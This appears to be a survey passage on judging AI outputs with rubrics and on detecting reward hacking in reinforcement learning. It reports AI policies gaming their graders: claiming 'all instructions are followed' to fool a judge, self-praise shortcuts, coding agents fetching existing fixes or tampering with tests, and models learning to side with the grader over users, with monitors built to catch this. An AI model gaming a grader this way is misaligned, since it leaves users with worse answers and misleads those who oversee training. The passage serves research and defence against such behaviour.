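Some of the disagreement may come from the experts' labels. People without expert training also marked 367 of the same criteria and matched the experts on 64.0% (κ = 0.281), while GPT-5 mini matched them on 72.5% (κ = 0.455). A second group of experts would have allowed a better estimate of the highest agreement a judge could reach.

Other studies report how well people agree with one another, and judges don't always reach that level. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers had a kappa of 0.82 with each other and 0.64 to 0.69 with the judge. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which covers software specifications, a single judgment by the judge matched a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria, and two reviewers matched each other on 89.6%.

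Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 judges on 2,458 human-labelled marks. The highest balanced accuracy was 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding trajectories, compared with averages of 94.5% and 90.5% for human annotators. Weaker judges struggled with the coding trajectories, which average 49,400 tokens against 7,100 for the reports. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, scored 89.3% on reports but 70.8% on trajectories. In one error, an agent refused to reveal a secret key but quoted the hidden instruction that forbade it. The criterion was whether the agent kept its hidden instructions to itself, but the judge passed the agent because the key stayed secret. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so judges may do worse on unfiltered training rubrics.

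### The direction of errors

Judges that mark criteria as met or unmet tend to be too lenient. Most of the judge's errors in *BLUEX v2* were false passes. Gupta and Joshi describe a weak judge whose marks were compared with those of a panel of stronger models. In medicine, its false positive rate was 10.3% and its false negative rate 6.8%. In science, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%.

When most criteria are met, a lenient judge can agree with human graders much of the time. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, collected 2,464 marks by investment bankers on spreadsheets, slides and other files that agents had produced. A judge that marked every criterion as met would agree with the bankers on 66.3% of them. The researchers therefore report F1 on the unmet criteria, which gives that judge a score of 0. With Gemini 3 Flash, their judging system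 Gandalf scored 0.864, at a fifth of the cost of the best of three existing systems, which scored 0.852. But F1 doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. A judge with 90% precision and 60% recall on unmet criteria has the same F1 as one with 60% precision and 90% recall, but misses four times as many unmet criteria.

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" can also be misread. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tests a judge of financial spreadsheets on 109 criteria, each with one clean example and one containing a deliberate fault. It counts a detected fault as a positive, so its false negative rate of 3.4% is the share of faulty examples that the judge passed, and its false positive rate of 0.31% is the share of clean examples that it failed. The judge was 98.2% accurate overall, but 11 of its 12 errors would have rewarded a faulty spreadsheet.

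### Judges marking their own outputs

Developers often choose a judge from the policy's own model family, and such a judge may be too lenient with the policy. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this with a ratio:

self-preference = false positive rate on the judge's own outputs / average false positive rate on unrelated models' outputs

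A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. To rule out vague criteria as the cause of higher ratios, the study used criteria that a program can check: formatting instructions from IFEval and unit tests from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above 1. On LiveCodeBench, eight were clearly above 1, and GPT-5's ratio was 20.

The ratio of 20 sounds worse than it is because GPT-5 marked 97% of the unit tests correctly, so the ratio compares two low error rates. GPT-5's own code also probably fails mainly on hard problems, where a judge is more likely to miss a bug whoever wrote the code. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after they control for difficulty, but the ratio of 20 is not adjusted for it.

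On HealthBench, with a majority vote of five judges as the reference, the ratios ranged from 0.71 to 1.54. Some judges were stricter with their own answers than with others'. GPT-5 had the highest ratio and overrated its own total score by about 4 points. Self-preference was stronger on criteria that describe faults and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals.

Leniency that raises every attempt's reward equally has no effect in group-relative training, but false passes also make it harder to tell good attempts from bad ones. Suppose a judge passes 90% of the criteria that responses meet and 20% of those that unrelated models' responses fail, which gives a Youden's index of 0.7. If the judge is 1.5 times as likely to pass a failed criterion in its own responses, its false positive rate on them rises to 30% and the index falls to 0.6. A test on other models' responses would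 miss this drop. In the IFEval experiment, a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

### Judges that lose to a constant answer

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares judges with a baseline that always predicts the most common rating without reading the response. On a sample from HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies that people rated on ordered scales, the baseline was right 60.0% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 54.6% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 46.8% and GPT-5.6 Luna 39.2%. Perplexity's Decider was right 63.1% of the time, but its training data included HelpSteer2 labels.

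A judge with lower exact agreement than a constant score can still be useful as a reward model. A policy would learn nothing from the constant, but the judges' scores contained some information about order. Their weighted kappa with the labels averaged 0.31, while a constant would get 0. The judges often chose a lower level than the human raters, which reduces exact agreement but need not change the order. Still, the comparison shows that 54.6% exact agreement is weak evidence of good marking.

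Evaluators can also try less simple baselines. On LFQA, a set of answers to questions from Reddit, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer was right 68.1% of the time, and no judge did significantly better.

Agreement among judges is a poor substitute for human labels. On all seven sets with ordered scales, Rao and Callison-Burch's judges agreed more with one another than with the human raters. On the most confident errors of Jev, a model that gives probabilities without written reasoning, the three language-model judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) likewise found that clarifying a rubric's wording without human labels increased agreement among judges but not agreement with people. Some of the gap between judges and raters in Rao and Callison-Burch's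 study may come from differing instructions. They wrote their own versions of the rubrics, while the raters had followed each benchmark's original instructions.

### Training a judge on expert marks

He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to mark as experts do. Their paper, *AdvancedIF*, presents a Meta benchmark of complex instructions with expert-written rubrics. For training data, expert annotators marked each criterion of a rubric as met or unmet and explained why. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick to imitate these evaluations, using about 5,000 prompts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, rewarding it for the share of its marks that matched the experts'. A program can compare the marks, so this step didn't need another judge.

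Fine-tuning raised the judge's F1 score against human marks on separate data from 0.515 to 0.656, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.728. OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger general-purpose model, scored 0.723 without this training. Matching o3-mini is useful if the trained judge costs less to run, but with an F1 of 0.728 it still makes many errors.

The researchers also used Llama 4 Maverick as the policy. Early in the project, the policy learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the judge. They report that the trained judge was harder to fool, but they give examples rather than error rates. They also added two criteria to every rubric, one against such claims and one against cut-off responses. The final policy met every criterion on 58.1% of the benchmark's prompts, up from 51.4%, as graded by o3-mini.

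### How errors affect the total

At the same error rate, a judge's mistakes distort the reward more on a heavily weighted criterion. Suppose a rubric has weights of 5, 2, 2 and 1. One attempt misses only a criterion worth 2 and earns a reward of 0.8, while another misses only the criterion worth 5 and earns 0.5. The judge gets one of the eight marks wrong, marking a criterion as unmet when the better attempt met it. If the error is on the lightest criterion, that attempt's reward falls to 0.7 and it still ranks first. If the error is on the heaviest, its reward falls to 0.3 and it ranks second.

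If errors are independent, each criterion adds the following to the variance of the reward:

error rate × (1 − error rate) × (weight / total weight)²

If a judge has a 10% error rate on every criterion, its errors on the heaviest one, which carries half the points, cause 74% of the resulting variance in the total score. Halving the error rate on that criterion would reduce this variance by 35%, compared with about 1% for the lightest. Evaluators should therefore check the judge most carefully on the heaviest criteria.

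The rule for combining marks also changes the effect of marking errors. He and colleagues gave the policy a reward of 1 only if the judge marked every criterion as met, and 0 otherwise. With eight criteria and a 5% error rate on each, a perfect response would earn the reward only 66% of the time, and a response that misses one criterion would earn it 3.5% of the time. A low error rate on each criterion therefore causes many false failures but few of the false passes that a policy could exploit.

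In the paper's experiment, this strict reward led to a score of 58.1%, compared with 53.6% for a reward equal to the share of criteria met. The benchmark counts a response as correct only if it meets every criterion, which favours the strict reward. The paper lists 55.7% for an equal mix of the two rewards, but the mix's three category scores average 52.8%, so it is doubtful that the mix scored between the other two.

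A rubric also needs a rule for scoring faults. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) divides a response's net points by the total positive points available and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. An empty response then earns nothing for avoiding faults, provided the rubric has positive criteria. But all attempts with more penalty points than the positive points they earn tie at 0, so a policy that often produces such attempts can't learn which is least bad.

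### Reward gain imbalance

Many judges can give a continuous score for each criterion instead of a plain mark. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, use the log of the probability of "Yes" minus the log of the probability of "No". They define a criterion's reward gain as

gain = average score when the criterion is met − average score when it is unmet

A criterion's real influence on the reward is its weight times its gain. If two criteria have equal weights but gains of 20 and 5, the first has four times as much influence. When the judge marks a criterion 0 or 1, the gain is the judge's Youden's index on that criterion. A criterion with a weight of 5 and an index of 0.4 therefore has less influence (2.0) than one with a weight of 3 and an index of 0.9 (2.7).

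Unequal gains can reverse the order of two responses. Take three equally weighted criteria with gains of 20, 5 and 5. Response A meets the second and third, and response B meets only the first. A meets more criteria and should win. If the gains were equal at their average of 10, A would lead by 10/3. But A's criteria contribute 10 in total and B's contributes 20, so B leads by 10/3. Fan and colleagues split the difference between two rewards into three parts:

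reward difference = base signal + effect of unequal gains + noise

Here the base signal is +10/3 and the effect of unequal gains is −20/3. On PointRubric, a data set with a label for every criterion, the judge Mistral-7B ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when unequal gains favoured the better response and 86.4% when they favoured the worse one.

The ranking got worse when Fan and colleagues tried to fix this by using the true labels to rescale each criterion's scores, so that responses that didn't meet the criterion averaged 0 and those that did averaged 1. The table gives the percentage of PointRubric groups in which the rewards reproduced the full correct order.

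| Score for each criterion | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mark, 0 or 1 | 31.4 | 62.8 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 74.6 | 85.1 |
| Continuous score | 75.3 | 84.9 |
| Continuous score with equal gains | 70.3 | 79.1 |
| Continuous score with extremes clipped | 77.2 | 85.4 |

Rescaling fails partly because dividing by a small gain leaves more noise than dividing by a large one. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, dividing by a gain of 20 reduces it to 0.1, but dividing by a gain of 2 reduces it only to 1, which is as large as the rescaled effect of meeting a criterion. The researchers also estimated the gains separately for each small group of responses, which made the estimates noisy. Rescaling with gains estimated from a large labelled set might work better.

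Continuous scores do better than plain marks, but the table can exaggerate the difference because plain marks often produce ties, and it counts any tie between unequal responses as a failure. In group-relative training, such a tie loses information but doesn't reward the worse attempt over the better one. With Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, plain marks picked a best response in 95.0% of groups, compared with 96.2% for continuous scores.

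Fan and colleagues' own method finds a low and a high cluster of scores in each group and clips every score to the range between the clusters' medians, so that one extreme score can't outweigh several moderate ones. They used it with GRPO to train Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria. Over three runs, the policy averaged 52.2 on WritingBench, compared with 45.8 for unclipped scores, 48.5 for probabilities and 43.3 before training. These differences are much larger than the variation between runs. But they didn't train a policy with plain marks for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether continuous scores are worth adopting.

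### Rewards from item response theory

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the weighted sum with the statistical method that Land and Bikel used to find wrong labels. They treat the criteria as exam questions and each response as a student. The probability that a response of quality z meets criterion j is

P = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

where bⱼ is the criterion's difficulty, aⱼ is how sharply it separates good from poor responses, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A small network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the criterion's text, and the researchers update it during training. The reward is the most probable z given all the marks, assuming that quality follows a normal distribution.

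Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, with every a equal to 1 and a standard normal distribution for z. A response that misses only the hardest criterion gets a reward of about 0.34, while one that misses only the easiest gets about 0.25. Weighting the criteria equally would give both responses two-thirds, so the method separates many responses that would otherwise tie. However, it does not use the weights in the rubric, so a criterion that an expert considers essential may have little influence. It also assumes that all criteria reflect a single underlying quality, which is doubtful when meeting one criterion makes another harder to meet.

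Yazdani and colleagues tested the stability of the rewards in several ways:

- When GPT-5.5 marked the same responses repeatedly, the share of pairs that stayed untied and in the same order was 5.4 points higher than with ordinary points.
- When the researchers ranked attempts with two random halves of a rubric, the two rankings agreed more closely than with ordinary points. The rank correlation was 0.15 higher on one science data set and 0.005 to 0.036 higher on the other three.
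- When they corrupted 20% of the marks on selected criteria, the new rewards stayed closer to the advantages from clean marks. With random errors on all criteria, or leniency towards long responses, a simple count of criteria met did better.

The tests support the method when a judge has trouble with particular criteria, but a stable reward can still be wrong. In another test, the researchers used a response's other marks to predict whether it met a criterion. Their model was no more accurate than a plain average of those marks at telling apart responses judged on the same criterion.

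In training, the method raised the average share of criteria met by Qwen3.5-4B 1.7 points above ordinary GRPO. For two other policies, the difference was −0.2 and +0.1 points, and each condition had only one training run. The practical benefit may be faster judging. Judging only the most informative half of the criteria kept Qwen3.5-4B within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full judging, and cut judging time almost in half on two data sets.

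### What to report about a rubric judge

A report on a rubric judge should give agreement for each criterion, since an average can hide a serious weakness. In *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash classified the length of 100 synthetic chatbot responses correctly 81.0% of the time but recognised only 14% of those that were too long. A policy trained on that criterion could write overlong answers with little risk of a penalty. The report should also show, next to each figure, the accuracy a judge would get by always giving the same answer, such as "the length is right".

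The report should also give false passes and false failures separately. For ordered scales, it should give the average amount by which the judge scores too high or too low. Gemini 3 Flash's total scores in the same test were 0.17 too high on average, but their rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.81. This leniency matters in group-relative training only if it affects some attempts at a prompt more than others.

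The correlation of 0.81 compares responses to different prompts, so it can't show whether the judge correctly ranks attempts at the same prompt. Testing that requires several attempts by the policy at each prompt. An evaluator can have experts mark every criterion of each attempt, compute rewards from the experts' marks and from the judge's, and compare the two rankings for each prompt with Kendall's tau-b. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) took ten trajectories from each of several points in training and found that the judge agreed with human marks on 89.3% of 664 criteria. Sampling several attempts at each prompt from those points would test the ranking as well.

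## Testing a reward model during optimisation

A reward model's accuracy on fixed data can become outdated during training because the policy changes which responses the reward model scores. Suppose a reward model orders 90% of pairs correctly when the responses are familiar and 30% when they are unfamiliar. If 5% of pairs are unfamiliar, its overall accuracy is 87%. If the policy changes until 80% are unfamiliar, accuracy falls to 42%, even though the reward model hasn't changed. Training speeds up this shift by favouring responses that the reward model overrates, so a good Youden's index can decline too.

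To detect this, a tester saves versions of the policy (checkpoints) at intervals, collects new outputs from each, and compares the reward model's scores with a better reference. The reliability of this test depends heavily on how good the reference is.

### How far accuracy can fall

The clearest measurement comes from an unusual setting, where the reward model forecasts experimental results instead of grading answers. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to how small language models are built and trained. The reward was GPT-6 Sol's prediction of how much each proposal would help, made after reading the results of 100 real experiments. At several points in training, the researchers tested the policy's new proposals in real experiments, using four proposals for each of 60 held-out research situations.

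The reward model ordered 72% of pairs correctly at step 16 but only 37% at step 128, which is worse than guessing. Harder pairs alone would have pulled accuracy down towards 50%, so the reward model must have been making consistent mistakes. For example, it overrated changing the amount of text that NanoChat, one of the model families, processes per update. It gave this change a reward of +0.7 to +1.25, but the true value was about −1.46. By step 64, the change appeared in 79% of the policy's NanoChat proposals, up from about 30%.

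In another run, Lin and colleagues recalibrated the reward model four times. Each time, they carried out 31 to 38 of the proposals it rated highest and added the real results to what it read. Accuracy at step 128 was then 61%. The two runs produced different proposals, so a fairer comparison scores the recalibrated run's proposals with both the original and the updated records:

| Training step | Accuracy with the original records | Accuracy with updated records |
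|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49% | 64% |
| 96 | 46% | 61% |
| 128 | 44% | 61% |

Recalibration therefore restored a useful signal, but accuracy remained below the 72% seen early in training. After the first round, the harmful NanoChat change fell to 8% of proposals. When Lin and colleagues tested the highest-rated proposals, the final policy's proposals brought an average real gain of 17.1 units, compared with 10.8 when they tested randomly chosen ones. Checking top-rated outputs finds the mistakes that training is about to reinforce, but an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy also requires a random sample.

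### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

Because open-ended answers have no experimental result to compare with, Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three judges that took no part in training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. For each subject, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO twice, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), using about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

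The design separates two causes of reward hacking. If the panel uses the same rubric as the training judge and rejects outputs the judge accepted, the judge misapplied it. If the panel prefers the trained policy when it uses the rubric but the original policy when it doesn't, the rubric probably leaves something out.

For judge errors, Mahmoud and colleagues look at criteria that the training judge marks as met at one checkpoint but not at the checkpoint 25 steps earlier:

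exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 8 of those points, the rate is 40%. To check for gaps in the rubric, the panel rated answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric. The table shows both results.

| Run | Exploitation rate | Change in overall rating without the rubric |
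|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% | −1.65 |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. HealthBench scores peaked at 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%, whereas with the strong judge they reached 31.9% and stayed close to that level. Both judges made similar kinds of errors, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a compound criterion (36% of cases), treated implied content as stated (35%), or accepted content that was on the right topic but didn't make the exact claim (29%).

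The exploitation rate could rise without any new exploitation. When a policy stops improving, few new credits are genuine, so criteria that flip between checkpoints by chance make up more of the total. This probably doesn't fully explain the medical run, because performance on HealthBench declined.

The panel is also not fully independent of the training judges. GPT-5.4 and both training judges come from OpenAI, and a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel members reject it. The panel would therefore miss exploitation of any blind spot that GPT-5.4 shares with a training judge. It could also reject credits that were correct. On about 6,400 marks by medical and science experts, panel members had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. That test doesn't show that the panel is more accurate than the strong judge,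 so some of the 15–28% may be the panel's mistakes. The weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5, which makes the rise in its runs more convincing. But the experts marked answers by GPT-4 models, and nobody has checked the panel against experts on answers from the trained policies, where it may be less accurate.

#### Better by the rubric, worse without it

In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it didn't. In the ratings made without the rubric, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, while factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. Answers became almost three times as long.

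Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% on criteria that require the absence of errors or other faults. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell slightly. They point out that this is a correlation. A direct test would be to add more criteria against faults and train another policy.

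The size of the reversal depends on the prompts and the instructions to the judges. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points in the same comparison. When judging without a rubric, the panel was instructed to look for padding and count false claims, so a preference for shorter answers is partly built in. No human raters checked which policy was better overall.

#### A signal from the policy itself

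A panel is expensive to consult at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge. The policy writes responses while it can see the rubric, and the tester computes how probable those responses are with and without the rubric in view:

self-internalisation gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

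If the averages are −0.6 and −0.4, the gap is −0.2. A value closer to zero means the policy writes more as if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, and the correlation between the gap and the panel reward ranged from 0.91 to 0.97.

The gap is useful for deciding when to stop training, although the benefit was modest. In medical runs with the weak judge and policies of three sizes, stopping at the highest training reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points of panel reward, while stopping by the gap lost at most 0.13. The gap can't be used to detect what the rubric leaves out, because it compares the policy with responses written to satisfy the same rubric.

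### When easy criteria make up for a serious omission

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger reversal after training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with GRPO. The model's score on HealthBench criteria specific to each prompt, the usual published result, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on HealthBench criteria that groups of physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The pattern held across three training runs and for an 8-billion-parameter policy. The paper calls the first score coverage, which is different from the coverage of a rubric, and the second appropriateness.

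For one prompt, "My baby has a fever," the trained policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. Length alone doesn't explain the result, since shortening the answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged. The researchers attribute it to the weighted sum, which lets a response that misses the most important decision make up the points by meeting easier, less important criteria.

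They tested this before training by editing the policy's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table shows how the edits changed the reward under the usual weighted sum and under their alternative, ProRubric. ProRubric groups the criteria and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it and avoids a named failure.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
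| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point, so removing the key advice had no more effect on the weighted sum than rewording it. This test costs far less than a training run and any developer can adapt it, but it finds only the shortcuts that someone thinks to try.

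Training with ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8, recovering less than two-fifths of the loss. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third. Adding up the criteria therefore explains part of the loss, but most of it has some other cause, possibly the missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues describe.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied both sets of criteria, so the appropriateness score isn't a clinician's verdict. Two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, also compared answers without a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained policy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 94%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained policy in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 90%. Either judge alone would have given a clear result for the science policy, but the two results contradict each other.

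### Finding when reward hacking starts

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when hacking begins, which makes it hard to evaluate a method for detecting it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by adding a known fault to the reward:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the response uses a chosen shortcut, otherwise 0)

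The shortcuts were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each shortcut on two data sets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench. They defined the start of hacking as the first step where the bonus noticeably inflates the average reward and the shortcut is common among top-scoring responses. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the starting step that came up most often.

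Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The table also gives an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a good response uses the shortcut divided by the odds that a poor one does. The last column gives an automated detector's estimate.

| Data set | Shortcut | Odds ratio | Start of hacking (step) | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
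| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |

Policies found a shortcut sooner when good responses already tended to contain it, presumably because training on the ordinary score also reinforced it. However, there were only six runs, and two of them showed no hacking, which suggests that another factor matters. Wang and colleagues think the policy rarely produced the shortcuts in those two runs. A short run without hacking doesn't prove that a judge is safe, since self-praise took more than 450 steps to appear.

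The damage was clearest on tests close to the training task. Ordinary training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On the general chat benchmark Arena-Hard, the policy that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 before training, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the problem.

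The detector is a language-model agent that reads the prompts, rubrics, responses and total rewards in the training log, but not the bonus. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut and then narrows down when the shortcut began. Its estimates of the starting step were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which looked at three responses from each of 16 steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

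These results are promising for diagnosing a finished run. They don't show that the detector would give an early warning, because it had access to the log from after hacking began. All six runs in the comparison contained hacking, so the false alarm rate is unknown. The judge in each run had one strong, artificial bias, whereas real judges have several overlapping ones.

Wang and colleagues also had five of the paper's authors label 120 responses for signs of the shortcut, without telling them which stage of training each came from. All five agreed on 85 of the responses, and nearly all disagreements were between neighbouring levels of a three-level scale. The audit shows that people can recognise these shortcuts, but it didn't check the ordinary rubric score, which comes from a language model with errors of its own. It also covers only 30 responses per run, and if reviewers find no hacking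 in a sample that size, the true share could still be about 10%.

### Shortcuts in agents' work

Coding agents can exploit both judges and programmatic checks. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team trained agents to fix software problems, with unit tests as the reward. The agents found shortcuts even though the team had removed later changes from the project histories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed only 47% of the time, so tampering was a sign of bad behaviour but not a successful strategy.

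The team then added a monitor that checks each trajectory for suspicious actions, such as searching for the original fix, and reduces the reward for them. After each stage of training, another agent reviewed a sample of trajectories, especially those that had passed or triggered the monitor, and added new kinds of shortcut to its list. The table shows average results on three versions of SWE-bench. The total pass rate is the sum of the other two columns.

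| Training | All passes | Passes with a flagged shortcut | Clean passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 68.8% | 28.6% | 40.2% |
| With the monitor | 61.1% | 0.6% | 60.5% |

The monitor lowered the agent's ordinary pass rate but raised its clean pass rate by 20 points. Without the monitor, the clean pass rate fell sharply late in the run while the ordinary pass rate stayed high.

These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the monitor that shaped the reward also classified which passes were clean. An agent could lower its flagged rate by abandoning shortcuts or by finding ones that the monitor doesn't detect. A second monitor that wasn't used in training, or people reading a random sample of the clean passes, could help distinguish these cases. Reviewing only flagged trajectories would not help, because it would miss the shortcuts that the monitor failed to flag.

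The Qwen Team found a similar problem with judges of web pages. Across 671 tasks, a judge given the code and screenshots ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but it agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual comparisons. When judges of this kind supplied the reward, the policy learned to write increasingly long code. Training with a judge given recordings of a program clicking through the page led to higher test scores and stable code length.

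In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its tool calls with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to pass failed attempts. Adding a style check stopped this exploit. *AgentOmnia* describes a filter that keeps trajectories for supervised training only if checks find them correct, supported by the evidence and free of leaked hints. Such a filter protects the examples an agent starts from, but reinforcement learning keeps producing new trajectories, so high-scoring ones need checking throughout the run.

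### Policies that side with their grader

All these tests check for shortcuts that a policy has already found. A policy may also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. During training, such a policy can behave exactly like one whose goal is to help the user, because the grader usually rewards helpful behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by fine-tuning a model on invented documents, which imply that the grader rewards one behaviour while users or developers want another. The researchers then count how often the model chooses each behaviour. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains why both beliefs are necessary. If a model learns only that its grader prefers one style of code and switches to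 that style, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that the user likes that style too.

When the method was applied to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, later versions sided with the grader more often. This matters for testing reward models because a policy that anticipates its grader's preferences may find errors that a fixed set of known exploits doesn't include.

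The finding comes from one training run. Some of the change might also come from later versions learning more readily from the invented documents, although teaching both beliefs in the same way should limit this. The method measures the policy's tendency to please its grader, so a developer can't use it to determine which of two reward models is more accurate.

### How far one training run generalises

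Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* how much the result of a training run can depend on the policy and the algorithm. They trained models that read images with a deliberately bad reward, which gave +5 for one exact refusal and −1 for everything else. The models hacked the reward in 48–53% of outputs with GRPO, depending on model size, and in 67–68% with RLOO. With DAPO, the rate was 67% for a 2-billion-parameter model and 46% for an 8-billion-parameter model, so the ranking of the algorithms changed with size.

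Larger policies hacked the reward less in one study but not in another. Yao and colleagues found that, under a milder but still faulty reward, hacking fell from 43% of outputs at 2 billion parameters to 18% at 32 billion. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs with the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose by about 25 percentage points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

Repeating runs is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. Each of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs used 16 H100 GPUs for about a day and a half, and they could afford only one per setting. Regrading saved checkpoints with a different judge costs much less than retraining and can at least show whether a result depends on the judging panel.

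Evaluators can also depend less on panels by using tasks where a program can compute the true reward for every attempt. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) does this with machine-readable rules, such as access permissions, and introduces one kind of fault at a time into the reward. Training on one overly lenient reward lowered the true reward in every repeated run, compared with training on the exact reward, and the loss was statistically significant in most runs. A test like this can establish that a particular kind of judge error is exploitable, but not how often a judge of medical advice makes that error.
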